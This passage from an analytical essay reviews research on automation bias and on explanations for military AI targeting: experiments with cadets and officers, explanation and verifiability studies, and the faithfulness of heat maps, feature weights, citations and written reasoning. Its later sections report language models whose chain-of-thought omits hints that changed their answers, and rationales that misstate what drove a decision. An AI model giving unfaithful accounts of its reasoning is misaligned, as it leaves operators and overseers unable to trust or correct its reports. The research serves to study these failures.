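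The explanation is plausible, but a switching rate cannot establish it, because the rate counts switches to right answers as well as to wrong ones. In practice the respondents identified 53 percent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. Someone who is right at first 53 percent of the time, and whose advice is right half the time, would switch in 23.5 percent of rounds if they switched exactly when the advice corrected an error. If they instead switched exactly when their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they would switch in 26.5 percent. The average in the survey, across human and AI advice, was 23 percent. People who are close to guessing also have good reason to listen to an adviser who has had "extensive testing and training".

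An appendix offers better evidence about people with a strong background in AI. Among respondents who did poorly in the practice rounds, about half of the switches after AI advice improved the answer for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with a lot. This supports the idea that people with a strong background rely on AI more appropriately, but it does not show that people with a little background do worse than those with none. Few respondents had a strong background, since three quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1.

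Respondents switched their answers most often when the well-tested human analyst, one of the four advisers, recommended it. They preferred the algorithm to the human only when the adviser was still in testing. Some of what looks like automation bias in such experiments may be a general willingness to take advice.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with AI advice, everyone could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice by eye. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Rates of algorithm aversion were almost the same, at 44.4 percent for the cadets and 45.1 percent for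 the civilians.

These percentages are misleading because their denominators appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted that answer, which should have removed about half of the rounds with AI advice. But they count 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the 524 expected without any removed (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions). For the civilians, they count 1,592 rounds, and the expected number is 1,560. The following table assumes that the counts include every easier round with AI advice and that the advice was wrong in half of them.

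| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted (reported) | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds with wrong advice (estimated) | 258 | 796 |
| Switched to the wrong answer (reported) | 20, or 8% of those rounds | 143, or 18% |
| Rounds with right advice (estimated) | 258 | 796 |
| "Algorithm aversion" (reported) | 229, or 89% of those rounds | 718, or 90% |
| Switched to the right answer (what remains) | 29 | 78 |

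The figures for wrong advice agree well with the paper's statistical model, which covers only rounds in which the advice was wrong. The model predicts that cadets switch to the wrong answer in 8.3 percent of these rounds and civilians in 18.2 percent. These are the better figures to quote, since nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right. The main finding is still that the cadets gave in to wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

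The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are unreliable. They imply that cadets rejected right advice in 229 of 258 rounds, but cadets could reject right advice only if their first answer was wrong. They had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice, and at that rate their first answer would have been wrong in only about 60 of those rounds. In most of the 229 cases, the cadets must have had the right answer, seen that the AI agreed and kept it. The paper therefore gives no good reason to believe that people reject right advice more often than they follow wrong advice, or that cadets are as averse to algorithms as civilians.

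The cadets may have been less averse to the advice than the civilians. When the advice was right, the cadets switched to the right answer in about 11 percent of rounds and the civilians in 10 percent, but the cadets needed correcting less often. The civilians had been right in only 52 percent of practice rounds. If both groups did as well in the timed rounds as in practice, the cadets accepted right advice about half the times they needed it, and the civilians about a fifth. These estimates are rough because one of the figures behind them is a small difference between two larger numbers, and a slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would change it a great deal. Comparing participants' first answers with the advice would settle the question.

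Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's education, which includes courses on working with AI, may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice, though they say they cannot prove it. The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation, that people who can tell the aircraft apart have more reason to keep their own answer than people who are guessing. The groups still differ after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The model also adjusts for an index of AI background, which did not predict who followed wrong advice. If the cadets' training protected them, it was probably not by raising their score on that index.

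The cadets took account of what the researchers told them about testing. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when told testing was still going on, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, but both show the cadets switching much less than the civilians.) It is sensible for operators to respond to evidence of reliability, provided that the evidence applies to the case at hand.

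Other features of the study limit how far its result applies to soldiers in general. Cadets are not experienced officers or sergeants, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, which earned them a small course bonus. The civilians answered in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets answered later. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, but accept that the later date explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. The design could not detect errors of omission, because nobody could revise an answer without first receiving advice. Participants also answered before seeing the advice, so their own answer became the anchor. And because the advice was wrong half the time, the study could not produce the long run of right answers that makes people stop checking.

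### When soldiers ignore the system

Dobos and colleagues found an even weaker influence of AI on trainee officers. At the Australian Defence Force Academy, 81 trainees watched video clips of about 20 seconds each, as if through the camera of a remotely controlled gun, and decided whether to shoot a person who approached friendly troops. In some clips, people and objects had labels like those an object-recognition program produces. Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly.

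The trainees did need help. In the sharper clips of one scene, the published estimates imply that they decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29 percent when the person carried a camera. They often shot someone who was no threat, and correct labels did not reliably stop them. The trainees certainly did not follow the labels automatically, but with 81 participants, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

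Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations. They had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes over information from an unfamiliar source. The warning cannot fully explain the result, because Skitka's students were also warned and still followed most of the wrong instructions. The tasks also differed. A trainee watching a man walk towards the gun was already looking at the evidence, while a student had to look away from a joystick task to check a gauge. The commander in the depot example is in a position more like the student's.

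Israeli military personnel also resisted an AI system in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, this time on a close replica of a system used in military targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 personnel in two experiments showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage, and explanations reduced this aversion. Greater caution when civilians may die is not a defect in itself, but it improves decisions only if the soldiers rejected more of the wrong recommendations, not just more recommendations overall.

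A commenter on Schneier on Security asked whether the personnel behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. The commenter quoted the paper's reference to reports that operators in Gaza approved some of Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Those reports, if accurate, do not necessarily contradict the experiment, because soldiers may distrust an algorithm when they consider one strike at a time and still approve its suggestions quickly when their superiors expect hundreds.

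Senior officers are also cautious about AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology used in a large war against a peer adversary and rated how far they trusted it. Nine features of the descriptions varied at random, including the technology's precision, its purpose, the degree of human control and the number of civilians killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 at the highest level of precision, 0.62 at the middle level and 0.59 at the lowest. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control over it. They also trusted it more under international regulation. Lushenko had expected regulation to increase trust, partly because international rules may spread accountability for civilian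 deaths, which is close to the moral buffering that Dobos and colleagues worry about.

Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, had already summarised military attitudes as doubtful about the merits of teaming people with machines. Such doubts might protect officers from over-reliance, but the officers surveyed were responding to a short description of a technology. High precision raised their trust most clearly, and an operator normally learns that a system is precise from a long run of correct recommendations. In Lyell and Coiera's review, consistently correct recommendations were associated with more missed errors, so an officer who is sceptical of the first recommendation may check the five-hundredth much less closely.

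## Do explanations help people catch the machine's errors?

Most experiments give little support to the common hope among designers that an explanation will keep operators checking even after a long run of correct recommendations. People who see an explanation often accept more recommendations, including wrong ones. The clearest exceptions are tasks in which the explanation lets people confirm an answer much faster than they could work it out themselves.

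### How an explanation is supposed to work

An explanation of the depot label would mention the sheds, the lorries and the single image from three years ago. The argument for showing it is that the commander will read it, it will expose a flaw (the age of the image), and the commander will recognise the flaw and then reject the strike or order another look. If each of these four steps succeeded 80 percent of the time, all four would succeed only 41 percent of the time.

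Each step can fail. A commander who already agrees with the label may not read the explanation. The explanation may mention only the sheds and lorries, without showing that the picture is old. A commander who reads "three years ago" while answering a radio call may not think about what could have changed since. One who does think about it may still approve, assuming that the software has allowed for the date. An explanation that makes the system seem competent can make this last failure more likely.

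Early studies seemed to support the argument, because people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87 percent of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanation.

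Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people online. Some classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, which the AI did correctly 84 percent of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test, of which the AI got 65 percent right. In each task, one group worked alone, one saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that favoured the AI's answer, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

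On the beer reviews, accuracy was 82 percent for people working alone, 89 percent for those who saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88 percent for those who also saw an explanation. Adding an explanation to the answer and confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

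The logic questions show how an explanation can fail to expose a flaw. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, all in the same tone and equally concise, so the arguments for wrong answers looked much like the arguments for right ones. The book reviews were a partial exception, since explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and they learned after each one whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and began to rely on it less.

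The researchers also tried highlighting the best evidence against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with low-confidence answers less often, but they did not become significantly more accurate, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw an expert's version of these explanations called the AI useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the confidence score.

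Explanations can raise accuracy without helping people catch the machine's errors. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce the errors people made by relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them. But people finished faster, found the work no harder and often made more accurate decisions.

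These results are compatible if the system is usually right. Suppose it gives 80 right and 20 wrong recommendations in a task with two possible answers. Without explanations, people accept 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly 70 times. With explanations, they accept 72 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly 80 times. That is 12 fewer wrong rejections but 2 more wrong approvals, so the explanations do more harm than good if a wrong approval does more than six times as much harm as a wrong rejection, as it may in an air strike.

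### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice about effort rather than an inevitable bias. A person can accept the recommendation with almost no effort, use the explanation to check it, or do the task alone. People weigh the effort of each option against the benefit they expect, usually without realizing it. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking worthwhile for someone who would otherwise accept the answer.

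Checking a recommendation is worthwhile if it takes less than (*h* − *a*) × *V* seconds, where *a* is the chance that the recommendation is right, *h* is the chance that the person is right after checking, and *V* is the number of seconds of effort that a right answer is worth to that person. If *a* is 80 percent, *h* is 95 percent and *V* is 200 seconds, the limit is 30 seconds. The times in the following table are invented.

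| Task | Time to solve it alone | Time to check the explanation | Without an explanation, the person | With an explanation, the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, path drawn on it | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | Solves it | Checks |
| Large maze, path drawn on it | 120 seconds | 20 seconds | Accepts | Checks |
| Large maze, path described in words | 120 seconds | 50 seconds | Accepts | Accepts |

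Only the drawn path in the large maze reduces over-reliance. If a right answer were worth twice as much, the limit would rise to 60 seconds, and the person would also check the path described in words.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only the exit it suggested, and others also saw the path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, showing the path made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. Later studies found less over-reliance when the explanation was easier to follow and when a right answer earned more money.

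The researchers had expected the path to help in the medium mazes too. Apparently, people change what they do only when an explanation saves them a lot of effort. The maze explanations were also unusually easy to check, because anyone who traced a wrong path would come to the wall, whereas military explanations seldom show an error so clearly.

By the same formula, if the system's accuracy rises to 94 percent and nothing else changes, the limit falls from 30 seconds to two, leaving the operator little reason to check. *V* is the value of a right answer to the operator, not to the people in the building, so it is lower for a commander who can blame the software.

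### Evidence a person can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes more generally that an explanation helps people do better than both the AI alone and themselves alone only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld compare this to mathematical problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it may take a very long search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link in turn.

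Some explanations let people check the AI's answer, while others that look similar do not. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI answers "Ulm", a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm it. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the reader still does not know whether the review as a whole is positive. In Fok and Weld's example, the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, so the AI's answer is wrong even though its reason is plausible. An AI can also give a bad reason for a correct answer. Software may label a building a depot because of a shadow, and the building may really be a depot. A commander who notices the bad reason may wrongly reject the label, or must identify the building without it.

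Some explanations let a person confirm an answer but not refute it. If the path shown goes through a wall, that path is wrong, but another path to the same exit may exist. Likewise, the age of the satellite image shows that the evidence for the label is weak, not that the army has left. Comparisons need more evidence. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the path to one exit would not help people judge whether it is the nearest of three, but that drawing the shortest path to each would. In the depot example, a planner who is told that the top-ranked aircraft is twelve minutes away also needs the figures for the others to judge whether it is the best choice.

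If people can verify answers perfectly, even a poor AI can help them. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10 percent of the time. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time alone would reach 82 percent by accepting the AI's answer only when it is right, and someone who is right 50 percent of the time alone would reach 55 percent. Both would recognise every mistake the AI makes, but they would still have to work out the right answer themselves. A commander has an easier task, because he or she can stop a strike on a building without knowing what the building is.

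To support the proposal, Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and people working with the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and people with the AI outperformed both. In the other three, which include Bansal and colleagues' tasks, people with the AI outperformed both, but they also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The five successes also differ from the failures in other ways, such as letting people question the AI.

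In the medium mazes, the drawn path allowed people to verify the exit but did not reduce over-reliance. Verification must therefore also take much less effort than doing the task alone, which fits Fok and Weld's remark that explanations help by making verification easier. In the book reviews, however, highlights seem to have helped people when the AI was wrong, even though they were not enough to verify its answer. Fok and Weld allow for some cases like this. For example, a doctor has good reason to doubt software that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, but they regard such obvious faults as rare.

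Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by whether the recommendation turned out to be right. Two borrowers may submit identical loan applications and receive identical predictions, but only one may repay. It would be odd to call accepting the prediction appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. This is a fairer way to judge a commander who used a recent image to approve a strike when the army had secretly left an hour earlier. But it cannot replace a count of the AI errors that operators miss.

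### Newer findings

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to study trust and found that many participants hardly looked at the explanations. They analysed responses from 283 people, who each made 15 predictions about whether a university student would drop out. After each prediction, participants saw the AI's answer and decided again. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants received no explanation, while others saw which facts had influenced the AI, either as highlights in a table, as a bar chart or as text.

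Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who received this test and passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed the instruction. In 44.8 percent of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. The 87 percent result probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers later considered the instruction too well hidden and had put it in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the same answer as the AI. Participants took about half as long over their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This saves time, but it does not help people catch mistakes they share with the AI.

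The explanations changed some people's minds. The table shows how often participants switched to the AI's answer after first choosing the opposite one. A helpful explanation would make people switch more often when the AI is right and less often when it is wrong.

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanation, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
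| Text explanation, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text explanations persuaded people without AI experience almost equally often whether they were right or wrong. The subgroup figures are only descriptive, and some rest on few cases. Overall, participants were correct 65.5 percent of the time alone and 72.3 percent with the AI, slightly below the 73 percent they would have reached by always accepting its answer. These results fit Fok and Weld's proposal, since a list of influential facts cannot establish whether a student will drop out.

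Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, including Vered and colleagues' two studies of 296 and 424 people. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. People did better when they put more effort into verifying. In one study of hiring decisions, warning people that the AI could make mistakes led them to examine its recommendations more thoroughly, but stressing their responsibility did not. The review covered only journal articles in English, so it excluded conference papers such as Bansal and colleagues'. The studies' tasks and measures also varied too much to estimate how large the effect of explanations usually is.

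In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, an experiment published in June 2026, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues examined why explanations might have both good and bad effects. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000. They set the AI to be right half the time, and also showed about half of the participants which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. On average, participants gave up a right answer for a wrong one 1.0 times and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times, so following the AI made their answers worse overall.

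Overall, people who found the AI's reasoning clearer followed wrong advice more often. They also considered the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with following wrong advice more often. In the researchers' statistical model, the effects of clarity through these two attitudes added up to 0.43. The direct effect of clarity was −0.26, meaning that people who found the reasoning clearer followed wrong advice less often when the researchers held their other attitudes constant. The link with responsibility resembles the moral buffering that Dobos and colleagues describe among soldiers.

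The experiment is weaker evidence about the explanations themselves. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, but they could not control how clear people found them. They also asked about clarity, competence and responsibility after the task, so people who had followed the AI may have described it more favourably for that reason. The correlation between seeing an explanation and following wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200.

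### Who needs the explanation?

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that explanations are more useful to the people who design and repair military AI than to those who use it in combat. An engineer who wants to know why software mistakes grain stores for depots can compare many explanations and then change the software. A commander sees one explanation, has little time and can only decide about one strike. A short explanation will leave out many of the factors behind the output, but a full one may take too long to read and require training in computer science.

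Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image-recognition system analysed a picture of a dog. Heat maps marked the areas that counted as evidence for two labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and the two maps were remarkably similar. Explanations like these cannot help an operator find an error, because they look the same for a right answer and an absurd one.

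Wood is more concerned that explainability will give false assurance. An armed force may treat it as a formality and assume that anyone with general training can then operate the system or switch between systems. Wood thinks that safe use depends on people who know their system as a handler knows a particular dog. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better in general but be worse than the handler at predicting what that dog will do. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, each with a different meaning, but doubts that he could usefully explain the differences to a stranger.

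Spillner and colleagues' hidden instruction shows how a force could give false assurance by truthfully reporting that every recommendation came with an explanation, even if most operators never read the explanations closely.

A defender of explanations can reply that Wood's arguments mainly concern accounts of how the software reasons. Operators can understand the date of an image, the number of independent sources and the next most likely label without knowing any computer science. Even operators who know the system well need facts like these. A commander who has learned that the software does badly with old images can use that knowledge only if the screen shows how old this image is. Familiarity with the system also becomes much less useful when a new model replaces the old one, and it may reduce checking if it comes from a long run of correct recommendations.

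Wood partly accepts this reply, saying that explanations might improve a well-trained team and that he is warning only against overrating them. He makes a strong case against relying on explanations in place of training, but his argument that they matter little to operators is much weaker for explanations that give evidence the operator can check.

### From the laboratory to the operations room

Most participants in these experiments were lay people with little at stake. Bansal and colleagues paid five cents for each correctly judged review, plus a bonus for high scores. Trained operators know more about their task, which should help them use an explanation. For example, an image analyst who knows how army lorries differ from grain lorries can check a claim that a student could not. Fok and Weld similarly write that people can verify an answer only if they know what a correct one looks like.

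Expertise does not remove the problem. Among the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, one gave 27 radiologists AI advice on breast X-rays. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. Another showed 92 radiologists heat maps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The maps improved accuracy when the AI was right and encouraged false diagnoses when it was wrong, much as the highlights did on Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews. A study of 124 police officers found no automation bias. The officers tended to follow advice that matched their own judgement, which again gives no protection when the officer and the AI make the same mistake.

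Direct evidence from soldiers is scarce. The lower aversion among the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* suggests that explanations can persuade soldiers too, but not that they help soldiers catch errors. Romeo and Conti also cite a simulation in which 142 participants managed uncrewed vehicles as evidence that informative explanations can reduce over-reliance. To compare the two results, researchers would need to test trained operators on planted errors with and without an explanation.

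Explanations could also be less effective in real work than in the laboratory. The AI in these experiments was wrong in 16 to 50 percent of cases, so a participant who checked its answers would find an error much sooner than the operator of an accurate system would. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they had been right, but a commander may never learn who was in the compound. The experiments on reviews and mazes also gave participants everything they needed for a right answer on one screen, which an explanation of the depot label cannot do.

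## Does an explanation show what the system relied on?

An explanation does not always show what the system relied on. People wrote the explanations for Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, so those explanations could not show how the AI had reached its answers. Software can also produce an explanation that has little to do with its own output.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A commander who reads an absurd explanation at least has reason to doubt the recommendation.

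### Testing an explanation by removing what it names

Suppose the software explains the depot label with "two long sheds and rows of parked lorries". A tester can cover the sheds and lorries in the image and run the software again. If the score falls from 90 to 20 percent, the explanation named something that mattered. If it falls only to 85 percent, the software relied mostly on something else, perhaps the gravel around the buildings. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, made this into a measure for text, which they call comprehensiveness:

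comprehensiveness = score with the whole input − score with the named parts removed

The result is 0.70 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. They also test the reverse by giving the model only the parts that the explanation names. If the score stays close to 90 percent, those parts were sufficient.

Blacking out part of an image may lower the software's score whatever that part shows, because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a large effect of this kind in software that classifies breast scans. They hid parts of each scan, starting with those an explanation rated most important, and measured how quickly the software's confidence fell. A lower figure means a more faithful explanation. When they painted the parts black, a widely used explanation method called Grad-CAM scored 0.347,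 almost the same as the 0.355 for a random ranking. When they made the network ignore the parts instead, the figures were 0.336 and 0.512. A supplier who reports that an explanation passed a removal test should therefore also report how the testers removed parts of the image.

### Heat maps and feature weights

Grad-CAM produces a heat map, which colours the areas of an image that most affected the output. It calculates how much the score for a label would change if the network's internal responses to each area changed slightly. A heat map can reveal that the output depended on the wrong part of the picture, but it doesn't show which features of that part mattered. A bright patch over the sheds could reflect their length, their shadow or the colour of their roofs.

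Some heat maps may hardly depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a network's learned values with random numbers and redrawing the map. If the map stays much the same, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. Some popular methods failed this test, including guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the result depends on the task, and guided backpropagation passed its redesigned version of the test. Both papers accept that nobody should use a map that is independent of the model.

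Feature weights divide the credit for an output among the inputs. One family of methods, which includes SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the depot score is 10 percent with the sheds and lorries hidden, 50 percent with only the sheds visible, 30 percent with only the lorries visible and 90 percent with both visible. The sheds add 40 points on their own and 60 when the lorries are already visible, so their weight is the average, 50. The lorries add 20 or 40 points, so their weight is 30. Together the weights account for the rise from 10 to 90 percent. But hiding only the lorries would lower the score by 40 points, not 30, because the lorries add more when the sheds are visible, and a single weight for each input doesn't show that difference.

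Shapley values have shown that networks used to identify military vehicles in radar images can rely heavily on the background. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examined eight such networks. They were right on 93 to 98 percent of test images, but 27 to 50 percent of the credit went to the ground around the vehicle. In the most accurate network, the ground received 50 percent and the vehicle itself 27 percent. The backgrounds differed from one type of vehicle to another, so the networks could partly identify a vehicle by the ground it stood on. Accuracy tests did not reveal this because the test images had the same backgrounds as the training images. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) reports a different training method that reduced the background's share to less than 10 percent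 in every network tested.

That is a good result for engineers, who can study thousands of images and retrain the network, but an operator with one set of weights has less to go on. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at showing how a network would behave if its input changed. They found that simply running the model again with different inputs can work better.

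### Past cases and "what if" explanations

Software can also justify a label by showing similar past cases, for example three training images of depots that resemble the compound. It usually finds them by comparing its internal descriptions of the images. The operator can check whether the images really are similar more easily than they can check a column of weights. But the search may omit equally similar images of grain stores, and the images it finds may not be the ones that shaped the model's behaviour.

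A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would alter the output, such as "without the lorries, the label would be 'warehouse'". Someone can produce one by editing the input and running the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this with a language model that misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. This is strong evidence that the names misled the model. They also gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but none made the agent better at predicting which edits would matter.

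A counterfactual covers only the change it describes. The lorries may be decisive, but the fence may be too, and nobody tried removing it. If a language model writes the counterfactual, it may not have tested the change.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten models that handle both pictures and text only part of the input for a question, asked them to predict their answer with the full input, and then supplied the rest. When the models had to name a film's genres from only its plot summary or its poster, adding the missing item changed a median of 70.1 percent of answers. For driving questions with half of the camera views missing, the median was 28.7 percent. The median change that the models predicted was at most 9.6 percent on every task.

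The film figure is high partly because adding or dropping one genre counted as a change. The instructions also told the models that repeating their answer was normal if the missing item would add nothing. Without that sentence, the predicted change for films rose from 10.3 to 32.0 percent in two models, though predictions across the tasks were still usually too low. In the depot case, a commander should therefore not be reassured if a language model answers that a newer image would make no difference.

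### Source citations

Many language models search a set of documents and cite a source for each sentence of their answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the sentence, from a faithful one, whose source also influenced it. A model may already have an answer from its training and then cite a document that happens to agree. The paper found that up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful in this way.

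*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with better controls. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available. Edits like this moved the citation for 9 to 15 percent of claims drawn from Wikipedia and 3 percent of claims drawn from other web pages. The model was small, and larger ones may do better, but three versions with extra training to answer correctly were no more faithful.

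For an operator, a citation's correctness matters more than its faithfulness. A link to last week's drone photograph is useful even if the model never used the photograph, because the operator can open it and look. But an unfaithful citation is dangerous because it looks like the origin of the claim. A commander may think the label came from a recent patrol report when it came from an old database entry that the report mentions.

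### Rationales written by language models

Language models can also give explanations in prose, and many now write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Although this is the easiest kind of explanation to read, it is the hardest to check because the model produces the reasons the same way it produces any other text. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models may invent justifications that match what the user expects.

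Turpin and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they put biased cues into questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on newer models that reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

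Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The rate depended less on a model's size than on its family and training. Three methods of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Whether the operator can see the model's reasoning or only its final answer also matters. In Young (2026), *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the same 12 models gave the wrong answer that a hint pointed to in 10,506 cases. In 55.4 percent of these, words related to the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its final answer. In 11.8 percent they appeared in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have found no sign of the hint in about two thirds of cases. Counting keywords is crude, since a model may write "pattern" or "source" without referring to the hint. Some models would also have made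 the same mistake without the hint.

Reading the model's reasoning does not solve the problem either. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models behave when told to follow a source they have reason to reject. In its reasoning, GPT-4o typically discussed the document's structure without mentioning that its answer would depart from the content. Claude typically argued in its reasoning that the document was misinformation, then departed from it in its answer. An intelligence officer who wants to know what an enemy document contains could instead get the model's opinion of it, with a reason that sounds responsible.

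The best evidence that explanations do show what a system relied on comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other AI models then predicted what the first model would decide in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The explanations improved these predictions for all 18 models, removing between 11 and 37 percent of the errors. They also helped more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer.

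But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

These results are compatible with the hint experiments, because a model may have learned not to mention a planted hint, while a patient's age is an ordinary reason to give. Written rationales are thus informative on average, which helps someone studying a model's habits over many cases. But a commander has to judge one case and cannot tell from the text whether that rationale is misleading. Tests may also miss some problems because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out, most examine only the reasoning a model puts into words,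 while other computation may have determined the answer.

### Models that need no separate explanation

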